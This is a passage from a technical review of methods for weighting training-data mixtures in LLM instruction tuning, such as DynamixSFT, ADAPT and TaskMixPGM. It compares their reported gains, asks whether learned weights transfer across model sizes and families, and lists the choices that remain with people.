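DynamixSFT beat the hand-set proportions by 1.0 to 2.6 points in these three comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored higher on eight of the ten tests, including GSM8K, where it gained 5.5 points, but it scored two points lower on MMLU.

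The comparison at 8 billion parameters may not be quite fair. All of the hand-set mixture's scores at that size are exact to one decimal place, while nearly all the other methods' scores use two. On Tülu 3, its scores on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval are also identical to those that Lambert and colleagues published. Shin and colleagues may therefore have copied the baseline from earlier work instead of training it alongside the other models. If so, differences in software or settings could explain part of the gain at that size, and part of the gap between the hand-set and equal mixtures. The scores for the 1-billion models don't show this pattern, so their gains of 1.0 and 1.7 points are probably more reliable.

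The method also requires someone to choose β and γ. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter model, the best β was 4 when γ was high and 7 or 8 when γ was low. A developer might need several training runs to find a good pair, which would reduce the advantage of a method meant to save trial runs.

ADAPT, from Kadasi and colleagues, also learns the weights during training, guided by validation loss. They compared it with equal mixing and size-proportional sampling on models of about 1 billion parameters. Another method, *mSFT* (2026), addresses tasks overfitting at different speeds. With fixed weights and a single stopping point, some tasks may get too many passes while others still need more.

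### Do learned weights transfer?

Systematic methods need much less compute if a developer can calculate weights on a small model and use them on a large one. The 2026 survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* lists the poor transfer of learned mixtures as an open problem, but it concerns pretraining. Before instruction tuning, a model already has most of its knowledge and skills, and these differ between models, so weights could transfer better or worse than they do in pretraining.

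There is fairly encouraging evidence that small models can be used to choose mixture weights for larger ones. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues ran trials on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and found a mixture almost as good as the one they found with trials on the 7-billion-parameter model. Li and colleagues found that models from the same family, such as the two Qwen models, had similar patterns of good and bad weights. They suggest that a developer might fit the constants on a small model and reuse the weights on a larger one from the same family, but they did not test this.

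Weights may transfer less well between token budgets. Li and colleagues found that the best weights changed as the budget rose from 5 to 200 million tokens. The weights they calculated changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so weights from a very short trial are the least likely to remain good at larger budgets.

Chanda and colleagues provide the main evidence on whether weights transfer between model families. They measured affinities on Qwen2 7B and used the resulting weights for Llama 2 and Qwen3.5 as well. The weights beat the default rules on all three models. But they did not calculate separate weights for Llama 2 or Qwen3.5, so the experiment does not show how much a developer loses by reusing weights from another model. SMART's weights, which are the same for every model, did badly on Qwen3.5 in the same experiments.

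Hand-set weights can also transfer poorly between models. The Tülu 3 team developed their mixture on Llama 3.1 models. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored higher than both equal mixtures on Llama 3.1 8B, but three to four points lower than both on Qwen2.5 32B. A developer who changes to another model family could rerun a systematic method with little extra thought, whereas adjusting a recipe by hand would require new trials and judgements. This may be a stronger reason to use systematic methods than their small gains on models that already have good hand-set weights.

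None of these studies tested whether weights found on a small model work on one with 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues calculated separate weights for their 70-billion-parameter model, and the other teams used models with at most 9 billion.

### What people still have to decide

Independent tests are scarce. The teams behind these methods compare them with default rules, hand-set mixtures or older methods, but none tests another team's method. Each team also uses different data, models and benchmarks, so we can't rank the methods by their reported gains. When SMART was retested on a different collection, for example, its advantage over the default rules mostly disappeared.

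All of the methods also leave important decisions to people, including how to divide the data. Li and colleagues divided Tülu 3 into six skills, while Shin and colleagues kept its 19 datasets. This choice affects even a simple rule like equal mixing. Equal mixing of the six skills came within one to two and a half points of the hand-set mixture on Llama 3.1 8B. Equal mixing of the 19 datasets lowered the score by about five points, though the tests were different. Calculated mixtures also depend on the grouping, because no method can change the balance within a group it treats as a single block.

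Someone must also decide what the weights should achieve. Li and colleagues add up the losses on all domains, so a given reduction in loss on safety counts as much as the same reduction on mathematics. This partly explains why safety received a quarter of the tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. Their method lets a developer multiply each loss by a number reflecting its importance, but the developer has to supply those numbers.

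To test the method on a specialised goal, the team used only medical questions as validation data. The method produced a mixture of 68% general instructions and 32% medical questions. A model trained on this mixture answered 76.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.4% for a model trained only on medical data. The difference is too small to show that the mixture was better, but the result suggests that developers could include a large share of general data without reducing medical accuracy.

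TaskMixPGM needs no validation data from the benchmarks, but a person has to choose ρ, which determines how many tasks to keep. Across the values Chanda and colleagues examined, that number ranged from 6 to 302. They report that several ways of choosing ρ from the affinities alone gave results that differed by a factor of ten, so they chose it by deciding how much of the task pool to cover.

A method can also recommend more data for a skill than is available. In the Tülu 3 tests, Li and colleagues gave precise instruction following a larger share by repeating the same examples many times. The IFEval score fell on both Llama models, though it rose on Qwen. They suggest generating new examples in such cases. Someone then has to decide what those examples should contain and whether they are good enough, and the weights may need recalculating once the new data is added.
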